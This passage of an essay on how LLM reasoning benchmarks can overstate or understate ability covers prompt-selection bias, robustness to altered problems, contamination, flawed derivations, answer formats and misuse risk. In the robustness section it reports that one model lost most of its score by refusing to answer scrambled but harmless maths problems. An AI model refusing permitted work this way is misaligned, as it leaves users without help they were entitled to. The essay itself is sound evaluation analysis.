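| Reasoning that checks each move but gives no method | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Method for this easy version only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

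In Stechly and colleagues' own results, the general method, which is to put every block on the table and then rebuild, did almost as well as the narrowest prompt on two models and better on Claude 3 Opus. This contradicts their conclusion that only the narrowest prompt comes near the 59.3 per cent. Both successful prompts contain a method, so the gain mostly shows that the models could follow a method, not that they could find one.

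Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the method is the same for 3 blocks and 20. Small mistakes that add up over many steps could explain this, so the researchers tested that explanation on long arithmetic expressions made up of one-digit sums. Five models got all 118 possible sums right when each was given separately, yet GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. Mistakes in the sums themselves therefore can't explain the failures, but mistakes in copying the rest of the expression or in choosing which bracket to work out next could still accumulate in the same way. The examples did carry over well on one task. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy at saying whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips stayed above 90 per cent until the series reached 31 steps.

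The obvious check is to test models on problems unlike the examples in the prompt, and newer models pass it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The prompt contained a list of common mistakes and two solved examples, both from other kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. However, some current models still gain a lot from outside help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 did much worse on an older set of planning problems when it worked without a system built around a formal planning language, whereas Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without the system.

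Worked examples can instead lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched a library of 114,000 solved problems for those closest to each test question and put them in the prompt. In small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, a single example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent, partly because the models copied steps that belonged to the other problem. The researchers then had models compare the two problems, write down general lessons and solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 34 to 48 per cent. The higher score measures GPT-4.1 with a library of solved problems, so it fairly represents some products but not the model alone.

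People also learn from worked examples, and needing one does not mean that a student cannot do algebra. A fair test for both students and models is whether they can then solve problems that the example did not cover.

### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and all of them have a true accuracy of 50 per cent. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 points. The total variance of the 20 scores is 20 × 5² = 500. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, give the factor that turns this into the expected lead of the best score. For 20 independent, normally distributed errors it is 0.418, so

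expected best score = 50 + 0.418 × √500 ≈ 59.3 per cent

The best prompt therefore appears to beat the average by 9 points, although it is no better than the others. With 5 prompts the expected best score is 55.8 per cent, and with 50 it is 61.2 per cent. Using 1,000 questions instead of 100 would reduce the overestimate, and the best of 20 prompts would then score about 53 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt were tested on its own random questions. Evaluators usually test every prompt on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together without making any prompt look better than another. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of r, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the best of 20 would score 54.7 per cent instead of 59.3.

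Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much the winner's score overstated its ability when they compared eight set-ups of one 7-billion-parameter model, with and without worked examples, chain of thought and random sampling. The winner's score was 1.1 points too high on average when all eight set-ups answered the same 64 GSM8K questions, and 6.9 points too high when the questions were divided so that each set-up had 8. The error was smaller with shared questions partly because each set-up answered eight times as many, which by itself reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.8.

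Held-out questions, which play no part in choosing the prompt, remove the bias. The winning prompt's luck on the first set does not carry over to a second set, so in the example the prompt's expected score there is 50 per cent. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that held-out questions serve a different purpose here than in ordinary machine learning. The model learns nothing from the first set, since its weights never change, but the researcher has adapted to those questions.

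Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, make better use of a limited set of questions by splitting it many times. In each split, they use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to compute the score, then average the scores over all splits. In their tests on eleven open-weight models, reporting the winning prompt's score on the same data used to select it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

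Selection can also make a good choice look bad. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared the prompt chosen by an automatic search with the search's other candidates, over 12 runs. The best of the others scored 0.021 better on the test data, which made it seem that the search had rejected a better prompt. After a correction for picking the best of 5 to 17 noisy scores, the difference was −0.001.

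The same problem affects comparisons of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publish only the one that scored highest. It is still reasonable to try 20 prompts and use the best, which may really be better. But that prompt has to be scored again on new questions, and questions from a held-out set no longer count as new if they were used to choose it.

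### Changed symbols, numbers and details

A model that can solve a problem in general should also solve it with different names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

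Part of their evidence was that scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an 80 per cent chance of solving each question would show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets by luck alone. Real questions differ in difficulty, which narrows the gap, but spreads of this size are not in themselves a sign of fragile reasoning.

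*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8. It also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in 4 of the 8. With only 100 original questions, a test can easily miss a small drop, so the other 12 models may not be fully robust either. But this evidence is much too weak to support the general claim that language models cannot reason.

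The experiment with irrelevant details is harder to dismiss, and Długosz and colleagues did not repeat it. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and showing the models eight worked solutions of the same question without the extra detail did not generally restore it. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has not represented the problem correctly, although a possible defence is that textbook problems rarely mention a number for no reason. Human readers might make the same mistake, and without their scores on the same questions it is hard to say how unusual the models are.

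*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that prompting a model to write a Python program was less robust than chain of thought when the names and numbers in problems were changed. If the model translates a problem into the wrong program, the computer runs that program as written, whereas a model reasoning in words may still notice the mistake.

In *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested derivations instead of word problems. In one prompt, q(a) = eᵃ and G(a) = −eᵃ + dq/da, and the model has to derive eᴳ⁽ᵃ⁾ = 1. The derivative of eᵃ is eᵃ, so G(a) = 0 and e⁰ = 1. The prompt also includes the intermediate result −eᵃ + dq/da = 0. The researchers changed one feature of such prompts at a time and graded 50 derivations per model and condition by hand. The table shows the percentage they accepted.

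| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 | FLAN-T5-Large | Llemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 | 70 |
| New symbols | 96 | 68 | 70 |
| Sides of each equation swapped | 92 | 62 | 64 |
| Different goal | 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Intermediate results removed | 80 | 76 | 36 |

FLAN-T5-Large, a small model fine-tuned on thousands of similar derivations, did as well on unchanged prompts as GPT-4, which had only five examples in its prompt. When the symbols were renamed, GPT-4 got one fewer of the 50 derivations right and FLAN-T5-Large got 15 fewer, so the equal scores had hidden a large difference in ability. When the intermediate results were removed from the prompt, GPT-4 got nine fewer right, which means that the prompt had been supplying steps the model could not always find on its own.

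Current models seem much less fragile, though not uniformly. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), recent Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models remained 97 to 99 per cent accurate when given a chain of thought with steps missing. But *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 tries to use the numbers in irrelevant sentences.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original text where necessary. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54 per cent for open-weight models. It fell by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, almost entirely because the model refused to answer. Its safety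 filters may have classified the scrambled text as an attack.

The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are good evidence that their scores don't depend on familiar wording. I would not read the low scores as evidence of such dependence, because a robustness test can also underestimate a model. This one requires a model to unscramble individual letters that it normally receives only as parts of tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted every reply that reached the output limit as a failure.

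### Questions seen in training

A model may also have met the test questions before. Suppose it has memorised a share c of them and solves a fraction p of the rest. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)p

If a model has memorised a fraction c of a test's questions and can solve a fraction p of the others, its score is c(1 − p) higher than it would be on entirely new questions. A model that has memorised 20 per cent of the questions gains 8 points if it can solve 60 per cent of the others, but only 1 point if it can solve 95 per cent. A small drop on new questions therefore shows that memorising the old ones hardly affected the model's score, but a strong model may still have seen them.

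GSM-Symbolic measures this excess by comparing models' scores on questions that had been public for years with their scores on new versions of them. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues considered a possible sign of contamination. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those questions happened to contain smaller numbers, every model would have found them easier. Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes in 2026 and found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose lower scores on the new versions they could explain only by the repetition of learned patterns. Both models scored lower only with the original prompt, which included eight standard worked examples, and the difference disappeared when the researchers reworded the solutions. The models may therefore have recognised the prompt as well as the questions. The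 retest included only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't estimate the effect in the largest ones.

New questions, like those MathArena uses, are the best protection. Corrêa and colleagues generated new planning problems and also made a version in which random strings replaced every meaningful name. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the original problems and 231 of the renamed ones. Its chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem anyway, for instance by working out that a grid with things to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban. This does not seem to have helped much, since its total fell by seven both in the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

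Recognising a type of problem is different from remembering an answer. Students prepare for exams with past papers, and this is generally seen as fair unless the same questions come up again.

### Right answers from wrong derivations

A test that marks only final answers gives full credit when faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer. LaMDA's faulty expression for the ping-pong problem would have been marked correct if a program had evaluated it.

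Wang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model copied an idea from a worked example about something else, splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18, and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions form such groups. This conclusion is true, although the researchers present it as an error. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must also be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The model reached the right conclusion without giving an argument for it, and only someone who read the derivation could tell.

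Competition results suggest that the distinction matters. Qwen3-32B solved at least 69 per cent of AIME 2025, where only the final number counts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6 per cent in MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO, where judges grade full proofs. But IMO problems are also much harder, so the gap doesn't measure the share of correct answers with bad derivations. Finding that share requires grading both the answer and the derivation in the same solutions. Yue and colleagues came closest in a small check on hard AIME problems, where they found no valid solution behind the right answer in 3 of 12 cases. Each model had many attempts, however, so the share is probably much lower on ordinary questions.

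Meadows and colleagues studied derivations in which the prompt already states the final equation, so only the steps can earn credit. Automatic scores based on similarity to a reference text are evidently a poor measure of whether those steps are correct. When the symbols were changed, the fine-tuned FLAN-T5-Large still scored higher than GPT-4, but human graders accepted 68 per cent of FLAN-T5-Large's derivations and 96 per cent of GPT-4's.

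A Lean proof establishes that the steps follow from the definitions and assumptions, but not that the formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. In the soccer problem, a + b = 10 and b = a + 3. If someone formalizes it with a and b as whole numbers, no values satisfy both equations. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that Mario has 7 years of experience.

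Viakhirev and colleagues prove their theorems in about 7,900 lines of Lean, with no placeholders for missing steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. An appendix matches each theorem to its formal version. The proof covers the mathematics of picking a winner, but it can't show that the theorems' assumptions hold for real data. One of them, that errors never have a negative correlation, failed in one of the nine collections they examined.

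Lean also doesn't show where a proof came from. It accepts a valid proof whether the model found it, remembered it, or took its main idea from the prompt. For many purposes, though, a correct answer is enough. Mathematicians publish proofs with gaps that others later fill, and a user who can check an answer independently doesn't need the derivation.

### Gains that come from the answer format

A prompt can raise a score without any change in how well the model solves the problems, simply because the marking program can read more of the replies:

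score = share of readable replies × accuracy on those replies

If accuracy on the readable replies is 70 per cent, a prompt that raises the readable share from 60 to 95 per cent lifts the score from 42 to 66.5 per cent. The new score is closer to the model's true ability, but the increase overstates the prompt's effect on reasoning, as in the finance example from the Formula-One study.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) separated the effect of worked examples on answer format from their effect on reasoning by correcting the format of replies before marking them. Relatively capable models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, then did best without examples, so the examples had mainly been showing them how to present an answer. Weaker and older models still gained from the examples, which supplied steps they could not easily produce themselves. This fits the large gains that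 Wei and colleagues measured in 2022 and explains why those gains are a poor guide to newer models.

Format requirements can also cause failures. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples, Llama 3 8B began to return many empty answers, and its accuracy fell sharply. Evaluators can detect both problems by reporting the share of unreadable replies for every prompt and by having a person or a second program read the answers the first program missed.

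Multiple-choice tests need another check because a model can get answers right by guessing or by favoring certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) compared the errors of 24 models and found that, after overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters. This pattern came mostly from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. To remove the effect of letter preference on guesses, Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model was right in every rotation. With four options, a model that always chooses A is right in only one of the four rotations, so it gets no credit. A model that guesses at random gets credit for an average of one question in 256.

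Following a format is a useful skill, because customers can't use an answer that their software can't read, but tests should score it separately.

### Help and risk

A capability that a model shows only with help can still be dangerous. The budget in the definition of the elicitation gap determines how much help counts, and when assessing misuse, it should include any help an attacker could realistically get. Once someone has written a prompt like the stacking method, anyone can copy it. An attacker could also use trial and error in place of some hints, such as those in the first Olympiad experiments.

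Several faults that inflate test scores matter little to an attacker. Memorised instructions work as well as newly derived ones, and a person can read an answer in any format. Fragility matters less if the attacker can reword the question and recognise a correct result. Low reliability also matters less, because a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

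The extra 9 points from choosing the best of 20 prompts are different, because they come from luck and disappear on the next set of problems, for an attacker as for everyone else. How much wrong derivations matter depends on how easily the attacker can test each result. They hardly matter if the result is, for example, a program that either runs or doesn't. But if the only test is to carry out a long and expensive plan, a model that is often right for the wrong reasons is much less useful than you would expect from its score.
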